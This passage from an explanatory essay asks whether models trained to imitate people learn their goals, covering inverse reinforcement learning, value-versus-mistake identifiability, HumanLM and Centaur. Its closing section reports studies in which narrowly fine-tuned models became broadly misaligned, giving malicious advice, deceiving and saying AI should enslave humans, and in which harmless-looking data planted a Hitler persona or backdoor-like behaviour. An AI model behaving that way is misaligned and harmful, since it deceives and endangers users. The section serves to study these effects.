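because the potentials in between cancel out and nothing remains to be earned after the last token. If the model gives one edit of a draft a probability of 0.6 and another a probability of 0.2, the first has a higher total by ln 3, or about 1.1. That difference doesn't depend on *v*. But *v*(*x*) can be different for every draft, so the probabilities don't show whether the editor would rather publish a polished version of a dull story or a rough version of an important one. They also don't show which words in the edit earned the reward, because a potential can shift credit from later words to earlier ones.

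A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the cloning loss doesn't constrain that number, which corresponds to the missing information. If someone treats the raw scores as *Q* values and calculates a reward from them, the reward will depend partly on whatever number training happened to produce.

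For plain writing, this ambiguity may matter little. Adding a token to a text always has the same effect, so nothing like the altered road at A can happen. The problem returns when the text has consequences. Suppose a model learns from a manager's emails to ask colleagues when they will finish their work. The manager might want to know the date, or might think that being asked makes people work faster, and the emails fit either goal. If the team then adopts a shared calendar that shows every date, only a manager with the second goal has a reason to keep asking.

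### IRL and cloning in practice

Route choice suits IRL because maps show where every turn leads and millions of trips are available. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips. The routes it recommended exactly matched 49.6% of drivers' actual routes worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a method that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. That is a relative improvement of 15.9%. The improvement was 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which Google's researchers tested in only nine metropolitan areas.

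These figures don't show how much IRL improves on cloning, because the baseline was designed by hand. The researchers ruled out cloning partly on practical grounds. A cloned policy must specify a turn at every junction for every destination, whereas a stretch of road can keep the same reward wherever the driver is going. For a city with 1,000 junctions and three possible turns at each, a full policy table would have 3 million entries, while a reward table would have 3,000.

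The learned rewards sometimes differ from what drivers care about. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, which in fact never closes. The model canceled out the mistake by learning a large positive reward for the gated stretch. Drivers presumably don't value the gate itself, and if it were ever locked, that reward would still direct them toward it. The rewards also predicted less well outside the region where the model had learned them. Preferences may differ between places, or the rewards may have absorbed other local quirks like the map error.

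*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) compared IRL directly with cloning, using taxi routes in Shanghai. The IRL model predicted routes better than a cloned model did, even when training data were scarce or the destinations were absent from the training data. This is better evidence that IRL learns something transferable. But the roads were the same in training and testing, so the test changed where the drivers wanted to go and not where each turn led. The reward function could also vary with the destination, which makes it more flexible but less like a single set of preferences.

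Rawat and Rust describe a harder test, a 2018 experiment that compared two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behavior from the expert's. Adversarial IRL uses a similar contest but is designed to separate the reward from the effects of the environment. When the experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs, the GAIL policy failed completely, but a robot trained with the recovered reward learned to crawl. It reached the same end in a new way, which is what emulation requires. However, the proof that adversarial IRL recovers the true reward applies only if each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. The second condition wouldn't hold for an editor who cares how a story becomes fair as well as whether it is fair.

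For language models, the measured differences are smaller. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2 models with ordinary cloning and with IRL methods. One of the IRL methods, a version of IQLearn, adds a penalty to the cloning loss:

−ln π(*a* | *s*) + *w* (*v*(*s*) + ln π(*a* | *s*) − γ *v*(*s*′))²

The expression in parentheses is the reward from Cao and colleagues' formula with λ set to 1, so the penalty discourages large implicit rewards. The penalty also ties the score for each token to the text that follows, which ordinary cloning doesn't do. The weight *w* sets the penalty's strength, and setting it to zero gives ordinary cloning. The method needs only the fixed set of demonstrations.

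On tasks that included news summaries and school mathematics, the IRL methods did as well as cloning or slightly better, with the clearest gains in mathematics, and produced more varied answers. The models were small by current standards, at 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured task performance and variety on general datasets. They did not test whether the models had picked up one person's aims, and a model could score higher on both measures while still giving credit to the wrong step.

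## Telling a person's values from their mistakes

The argument that a model learns a person's goals by learning to predict their outputs starts from the premise that those goals cause what the person writes and chooses. But people's beliefs and how well they reason also affect what they do. An editor who prints a wrong total may have wanted that number, misread the figures or added them up badly.

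Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become rarer the more reward they lose. Many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses it. People usually underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish sooner. An observer who allows only for random mistakes has no reason to prefer that explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

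### One behavior, four explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explain a person's behavior with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's skills and biases. They prove that behavior alone never determines a unique pair of reward function and planner.

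Suppose the newspaper's editor leaves the last item out of every total. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the editor wants | How the editor chooses | What a competent assistant with the same reward would print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Totals without the last item | Picks the total with the highest reward | The editor's total |
| Contrary | Any total except that one | Picks the total with the lowest reward | Any other total |
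| Habitual | Nothing (the reward is always zero) | Leaves out the last item regardless | Anything |
| Careless | Correct totals | Aims for the highest reward but overlooks the last item | The correct total |

Any reward function can fit the editor's behavior, because a researcher can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward. Watching the editor in more environments can help separate means from ends, but only if the observer knows how the editor plans. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

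### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't single out the sensible explanation.

The shortest planner and reward that fit the editor produce the editor's behavior when the planner runs on the reward. Adding a brief instruction to behave this way whatever the reward is, and setting the reward to zero, turns this program into the habitual explanation and makes it only slightly longer. Similar steps produce the skilled and contrary explanations. The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps are short, as they are in most ordinary languages.

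This shows only that the bad explanations are close to the simplest. The careless explanation could still be the shortest way to produce the editor's behavior, by a small margin. Small margins can matter because the usual way of turning program length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible explanation to be much longer than the shortest one. They conjecture that it is, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

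But the behavior is complicated too, since it includes all of these effects. Dividing it into values and mistakes probably takes extra information, though nobody has proved this. The brain may have no clean boundary between the two, and a program that only has to reproduce the behavior doesn't need to mark one.

Physicists face a similar problem in separating the laws of nature from the conditions the universe started in, since a "law" could simply list everything that ever happens. They can address it by setting up new starting conditions and checking whether the same laws hold. The nearest equivalent for a person is to give them a new goal, for example by paying them, and this works only if they want the money.

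The contrary explanation is harder to dismiss, because maximizing a reward and minimizing its negative are the same calculation. Developers do the latter when they train a model to minimize its loss. So every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture.

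Changing the measure of simplicity to include a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either, but looking beyond behavior might. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win the money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but one decision procedure uses the cards and the other uses Bob's manner. Someone who could inspect the procedure could tell which one she used, as long as they knew which parts of it referred to the cards and which to Bob. Working that out in a brain is also a hard problem.

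### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires assumptions that behavior can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions. Even infants who saw someone try to pull a dumbbell apart and lose their grip pulled it apart themselves. Assuming that people are usually competent rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what they do. But it doesn't rule out mixed explanations, such as that an editor acts from habit in sports stories and with perfect skill elsewhere, so the assumptions need to be more specific about human psychology.

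*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation. The model represents temptation by multiplying the value of a reward *d* days away by 1/(1 + *kd*). If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But they would rather have $110 in 31 days (worth about $3.44 now) than $100 in 30 days (about $3.23), until the thirtieth day arrives and they take the $100.

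In one test, a simulated person went to a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to the cafe that avoided the donut store. From these trips, a model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. A model that did account for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split, but they clearly didn't just count visits.

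### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers who model known biases have to list them first. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn from data how a demonstrator plans. They simulated demonstrators moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were shortsighted, easily tempted or overconfident. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an agent could collect by planning with the rewards they had inferred.

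| How the researchers modeled the demonstrator | Average share of reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 85–86% |
| Learned both together without that starting point | About 0% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without some assumption that the demonstrator was competent, the agent learned almost nothing useful from 8,000 demonstrations.

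Learning the planner helped, but it required using a neural network that could plan only approximately. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though the loss may be smaller with newer networks. The method also relies on a person having the same biases in similar tasks, so it wouldn't suit an editor who is careless with numbers but careful with names.

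### What a wrong model costs

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether the smoker wants to smoke, and assumes that people do what they prefer 88% of the time. Each day of smoking then multiplies the odds that the smoker wants to smoke by about seven. After ten days, those odds are more than 400 million to one. If the smoker wants to quit, the observer's estimate is now worse than the even odds it started from, and more data of this kind will make it worse still.

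Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same problem in simulations, which they used because nobody can be sure what real people's rewards are. Treating systematically biased people as noisily rational could give worse results than making no inference at all. In many cases, they needed only the right type of bias, not its exact strength. Even the wrong model of shortsightedness did much better than a model that ignored shortsightedness.

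They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their values than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged much the same way under all four rewards tested. Watching this driver reduced the observer's uncertainty by only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats. A more shortsighted driver went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching that driver removed about half the uncertainty. Similarly, an editor with unlimited time would fix everything, but a rushed editor might reveal which problems they care about most by what they fix first.

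### Learning from several imperfect people

Researchers may be able to say roughly how large a person's mistakes are even without a detailed model of that person's biases. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use such estimates to learn from several people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. Someone states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

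Suppose one editor's stories are fair but long, and another's are short but slanted. A researcher assumes that each editor earns at least half of the highest possible reward. A reward for brevity alone would give the first editor nothing, so the researcher rules it out. A reward for fairness alone is ruled out in the same way, because the second editor would earn nothing. Rewards that value both fairness and brevity can remain, even though neither editor has shown how to achieve both.

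Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never makes the set of possible rewards larger. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the remaining rewards can all favor the best behavior even if no demonstrator comes close to it. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method that ranks demonstrators stay wrong by a fixed amount, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. But a declared limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Their method also needs a rule to avoid choosing a reward that is the same for everything.

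To model a single editor, the newspaper could treat the editor's work on quiet mornings and on busy evenings as coming from two demonstrators. This would make sense only if the editor wants the same things at both times.

### Asking the person

The editor could also say whether a total was a mistake. That answer would supply the kind of information that Armstrong and Mindermann show is missing from behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to collect people's judgments instead.

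Answers need interpreting too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that learning from stated preferences requires a model of how people form them, and that a poor model can produce a poor estimate of the reward. They ran studies to test whether people can be influenced to answer as such a model assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that what people say they value can also change with something as minor as the order of the questions. The editor may be reliable about an addition error but much less reliable about whether they favor one political party.

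### When one value depends on another

Even a correct ranking of a person's preferences may leave out why they hold them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't express that she values the first because of the second. An inverse reinforcement learning system might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

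De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value by adding any value it has in itself to the difference it makes to other outcomes. If avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam and she believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccine is worth 6. If she learns that she is immune, the vaccine is worth nothing. This structure also helps predict preferences a person has never shown. Most people have never had to act on their preference for a bedroom without scorpions, but we can infer it from the value they place on their health.

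The objection applies to using one number per outcome as a complete description of someone's values, and doesn't rule out reward functions. A reward for being healthy, combined with a model of what Miriam believes about vaccines, would explain her choice and predict that she would skip the vaccine if she were immune. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. But the model has to use Miriam's own beliefs, including any false ones. If she smokes only because she thinks it is harmless, it is unclear whether an assistant should serve the preference she has or the one she would have if she knew the facts.

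### A clone that copies the mistakes

A model can still clone the editor perfectly without distinguishing between the skilled, contrary, habitual and careless explanations, because they all predict the same totals. This weakens the first premise of the prediction argument. The editor's goals may help cause every edit, but predicting the edits requires only the combined effect of goals, beliefs and mistakes. If the editor acts purely from habit, there may be no current goal to find.

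The difference matters once the newspaper wants the clone to keep the editor's aims but drop the editor's errors. The clone then has to distinguish the two, and neither the edited stories nor the training loss provides a way to do that.

Pretraining might help a model tell a person's values from their mistakes. The training text includes many people apologizing for bad arithmetic, regretting smoking and correcting one another. It therefore contains human judgments about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks because it sees only behavior. A pretrained model may use these judgments to infer that the editor wanted correct totals.

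But such a guess reflects what most people want. Suppose the stories report casualties, and the last item is always the unconfirmed deaths, which the editor deliberately leaves out of the total. A model that "corrects" the total would remove one of the few things in the files that distinguish this editor from others. Asking the editor would show whether the omission was deliberate.

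## Models trained on real people's words and choices

Researchers have fine-tuned language models on real people's novels, online comments and choices in psychology experiments. Many of these models imitate or predict people well. It is harder to tell whether they have learned anything about people's goals, because a model can often pass tests by copying form or continuing a pattern.

### Writing like a particular author

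In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how well models and 28 human writers could imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers had or were working toward a master's degree in creative writing. Writers and models produced passages of up to 450 words, and readers chose between a human passage and a model's without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel.

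In one condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same prompt as the writers, which included 20 excerpts from the author's books. In the other, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means readers favored the models.

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
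|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 | 5.42 |

These ratios can make the preference look stronger than it was. They divide the model's odds of winning by the human's, so 8.16 corresponds to choosing the model's passage 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. For quality, the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's passage 58% of the time. Still, fine-tuning clearly reversed their preference, and the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors.

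In *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2026), Dhillon suggests that the fine-tuned models learned each author's recurring rhythms and word choices, and so relied less on generic literary phrasing. Consistent with this, an AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. The test prompts also supplied the content. In the notes for one passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, the narrator repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and finds a strange solace in it. Moshfegh had already decided what would happen and how her narrator would feel about it, so the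 model only had to find words that sounded like hers.

Copying the author's form could therefore explain the whole result, which is reasonable for a study of style. The test passages also weren't a new kind of situation, because the model had trained on the author's other work, though not on those passages.

Form and purpose are hard to separate in literature. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that a style like Marilynne Robinson's depends on judgments made sentence by sentence, such as how long to delay the end of a thought. A model that makes those judgments well in new sentences may have learned some of what Robinson is trying to do with her prose. To test whether a model has learned an author's wider aims, researchers would have to leave the plot open and see what the model has a character do next.

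### The right tone with the wrong opinion

Online comments provide a better test, because a comment can sound exactly like someone and still express a view they would reject. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 216,000 responses from 26,000 people. The responses included YouTube comments on the news, Amazon book reviews, Reddit replies about personal dilemmas, comments on political blogs, conversations with AI assistants and emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers used several methods to train a small model, Qwen3-8b, to respond as a given user would. Except in the AI conversations, the prompt included a profile of the user, which another model had written from up to 20 of the user's earlier responses.

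Plain fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the real responses. HumanLM, the paper's proposed method, also trains the model to describe the beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating behind a user's response. A second model scores how well each description fits what the user wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards the descriptions that score well. It also rewards complete responses that make the same points as the user's.

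To compare the methods, a judge model picked out one to three key points in each real response and scored how well the simulated response reflected them. It deducted points for unsupported or conflicting content. These are the average scores out of 100.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5 |
| No further training, model reasons before responding | 8.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning on real responses | 6.5 |
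| Fine-tuning on real responses plus synthetic reasoning | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on responses | 10.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on responses, model reasons first | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Every method scored low, and plain fine-tuning made the model worse than it was before training. Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model mimicked users' tone well, but its responses were too long and often took the opposite side from the user. We would expect this from the earlier loss calculation, because tone affects far more of a comment's words than opinion does.

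But the researchers don't say how often the model reversed a user's opinion, and their more detailed scores suggest a broader problem. On the Reddit replies, fine-tuning lowered the score for stance from 38.8 to 22.7 and the score for communication, which covers things like whether the user is direct and gives evidence, from 16.2 to 7.9. If the model had kept the user's manner and lost only their opinions, its communication score shouldn't have fallen so much. The model may simply have become worse at writing relevant replies, which would be a loss of skill rather than evidence that it had learned the wrong goal.

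The decline didn't occur everywhere either. On conversations with AI assistants, the average score across beliefs, goals and the other states rose from 7.6 to 9.9 after plain fine-tuning. On the emails, it barely changed, from 25.5 to 24.8. The study is good evidence that imitating responses can fail to capture opinions, but weaker evidence that it usually makes a model worse at capturing them.

### How far to trust a model as judge

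HumanLM trains a model to score well with a judge of this kind, and plain fine-tuning doesn't, so the test favors HumanLM. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by using GPT-5 mini as the judge in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked the methods in the same order on the political comments. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a bias in one judge, but all three could share a bias, such as giving higher scores to responses that state an opinion outright.

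The researchers also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and rate how closely three simulated replies resembled their own. HumanLM's reply got the highest rating from 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for the original model when it reasoned first and 27.9% for the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Human raters therefore also favored HumanLM. But they saw no improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning, which had raised the judge model's score from 8.4 to 10.4. A two-point gap on the judge's scale may mean little to the person being imitated.

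The plain fine-tuned model's low score is the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning teaches only behavior, but it comes from model judges alone. The model wasn't among the three that people rated, nor was it included in a comparison that converts each text to a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

HumanLM's own score can't come from tone alone, because the judge looked for the points the user made. But the score doesn't show that the model learned the user's lasting goals. In this study, a goal is what someone wants to achieve with a single reply, such as giving the poster advice. A model could often guess that, and the user's stance, from the profile or from what most commenters would say. The test posts were newer than the training posts but came from the same platforms, so the model never had to predict, for example, a book reviewer's political comments.

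### Predicting choices in experiments

A model trained on people's choices has less tone to copy than one trained on their writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each transcript describes the task and then lists one participant's choices along with any feedback. Only the choices counted toward the training loss. The resulting model, Centaur, imitates experimental participants in general rather than any one person.

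For participants who weren't in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and an average of 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a participant actually made.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better.

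| What was new | Llama | Centaur | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story: magic carpets replace spaceships in a familiar task | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| The structure: three options, after training on two or on more than three | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| The subject: logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.92 | 1.65 | None |

Even after improving on logical reasoning, Centaur typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of only about 19%, up from about 15%. It predicted people's behavior well in six further experiments, which included moral decisions and economic games.

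These are much better tests of generalization than the ones for author style or online comments. They show that fine-tuning taught Centaur something that applies across experiments. That could be a goal participants usually have, such as earning points, or a habit they carry from one task to another, such as how often they repeat their last choice.

### Removing the instructions

One way to distinguish these possibilities is to remove the task from Centaur's prompt. Xie and Zhu did this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* and found that Centaur could still beat the specialized models. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it couldn't see the participant's earlier choices.

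In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden by pressing one key to plant a tree and J to reject it.

In one test, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn. Centaur beat the specialized models on all four tasks. This isn't strong evidence of a shortcut, because an attentive reader could work out the garden task from its record, which includes the points each choice earned and the points the other choice would have earned.

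A stricter test removed the trees, gardens and points, leaving only the keys that the participant had pressed. Centaur then had no information about what the participants were trying to achieve, but the patterns in the key presses were enough for it to beat the specialized models on two of the four tasks.

In the third test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output J whenever the marker before each choice appeared, whatever else the text contained. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes this as an instruction to choose option A, but Liu and Ding used different wording. Centaur mostly didn't follow the order and still predicted participants' choices better than the specialized models did. Liu and Ding take this as a sign that Centaur doesn't understand instructions.

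That conclusion is doubtful, because Centaur was trained to predict what the participant does, not to obey the prompt. The participants never saw the added instruction, and their recorded choices don't follow it. Someone who understood the instruction might reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring it, and predict accordingly. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) describes Centaur similarly, as reading a story about a participant and predicting how it continues rather than taking part in the experiment.

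On all four tasks, Centaur also predicted choices better with the original prompt than with any altered version. It therefore seems to use both the task and the patterns in earlier choices. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, told Live Science that the tests don't refute the broader project but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published the article.

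Beating the specialized models may also be easier than it sounds. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to one participant at a time, whereas the Centaur comparison tested them on people they hadn't been fitted to. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models predicted choices on the spaceship task about as well as Centaur did, without any training on the task and with only information about how it works. Good predictions on that task therefore don't require fine-tuning on human choices.

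Another result suggests that Centaur relies on more than simple patterns. Binz and colleagues had it predict moves in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players, but only 35% of the time about artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. In an earlier study, human participants given the same task had also predicted human players more accurately than artificial ones.

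### Predicting one choice and playing the whole game

In most of these tests, Centaur predicted a person's next choice after seeing all of their earlier ones. Namazova and colleagues explain why this can be misleading. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays more at first, then the right one does, and the person switches once. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will correctly predict 98 of the last 99 choices. But if the same model plays the game by itself, it will never switch and will miss most of the payouts in the second half.

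The researchers let Centaur play a game like this, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. It adapted only weakly when the better machine changed, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Before fine-tuning, Llama adapted better, although it was worse at predicting choices. The choices in this prediction test came from a simulated learner, not from people.

De Haan and colleagues found the same split between predicting and playing in Pong. The point of the slot-machine game is to win rewards, so fine-tuning seems to have improved Centaur's predictions but made it worse at pursuing the players' goal. Of the Centaur results, this one most directly suggests that the model copied behavior without the goal behind it, but it comes from a single simple game.

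The evidence from another slot-machine game is mixed. People explore more in this game when they have more turns left, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, scored about as well as people did (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. But when Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine, they found neither the effect of the remaining turns nor the improvement that people show as a game goes on. Both sets of results could be correct, because players can reach similar totals in different ways.

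Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. The player has to work out an unstated rule from feedback, then notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialized model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and played more like a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's.

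Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that the same training would work on almost any data with regular patterns, including data from imaginary people who remember long lists better than short ones. This is a serious problem if Centaur is supposed to explain how minds work. It matters less here, because a method that can learn almost anything might still learn people's goals when it trains on real people. But accurate prediction alone can't show that it has learned those goals.

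### How much of one person do these models learn?

Of these three projects, only the author study trained a separate model on each person's work, and that study tested style. HumanLM and Centaur each trained one model on data from thousands of people. Both models get their information about an individual from the prompt, which contains a profile or a list of earlier choices. These results therefore can't show what a model would learn from fine-tuning on one person's attitudes or decisions.

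They also don't show how much the models' success depends on information about the individual. Like the digital twins that stay close to the population average, HumanLM might do well on Reddit by learning what most people say to someone whose spouse has lied to them. Researchers could check this by giving the model another user's profile. If its responses matched the original user's almost as well, it would be predicting what commenters in general would say.

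The same check would be useful for a model trained to imitate one person. If a model fine-tuned on the newspaper editor's changes predicts a different editor's changes equally well, it has probably learned how editors work in general, even if it describes a change as something the first editor would want.

Some chess players leave records of thousands of games, which makes it easier to train a model on one individual. But nearly all players want to win, and a chess model can usually play to win before it sees any one player's games. Reproducing a player's favorite openings and typical blunders therefore wouldn't show whether the model had learned a goal from that player. A better test would use a player whose aim changes with the situation, such as one who plays safely for a draw whenever a draw is enough to win the tournament. Researchers could train a model on that player's games with the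 tournament standings included, then give it familiar positions with new standings. A model that had learned only the player's habits should play the same way whatever the standings.

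## How narrow fine-tuning spreads to a whole persona

The chess test uses new positions in the same game to look for a player's aim. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. Suppose the newspaper's model, fine-tuned only on the editor's political stories, began to give opinions about schools or religion. It might have learned the editor's values and applied them to these subjects. Or it might have matched the editor to a familiar type of person and produced the opinions typical of that type.

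### Insecure code and bad car advice

In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

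In a control version, the researchers kept the insecure code but gave the user an innocent reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Training on this version did not make the model misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause. Hiding a flaw from a user implies that whoever wrote the code is malicious, while supplying one for a lesson implies that they are helpful. This suggests that fine-tuning can respond to the purpose behind an output. A simpler explanation is that the model trained on the control version learned only to do what the user asked, which it already did.

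*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. The misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it doesn't depend on the loss of that training. Training on 200 harmless examples undid the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Because the change reversed so easily, it looks more like a switch between patterns the model already had than like new learning.

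### Old bird names and Hitler's favorite composer

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of U.S. states as 38. Similarly, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

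Another dataset contained 90 details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and doesn't identify Hitler on its own. After training on them, the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning led the model to an individual rather than a type, but the model got his opinions from pretraining. Pretraining data has no such record of an ordinary newspaper editor.

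It isn't obvious why the bird model should become Victorian about everything, since being Victorian only about birds would fit the examples equally well. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bayes' rule:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona)

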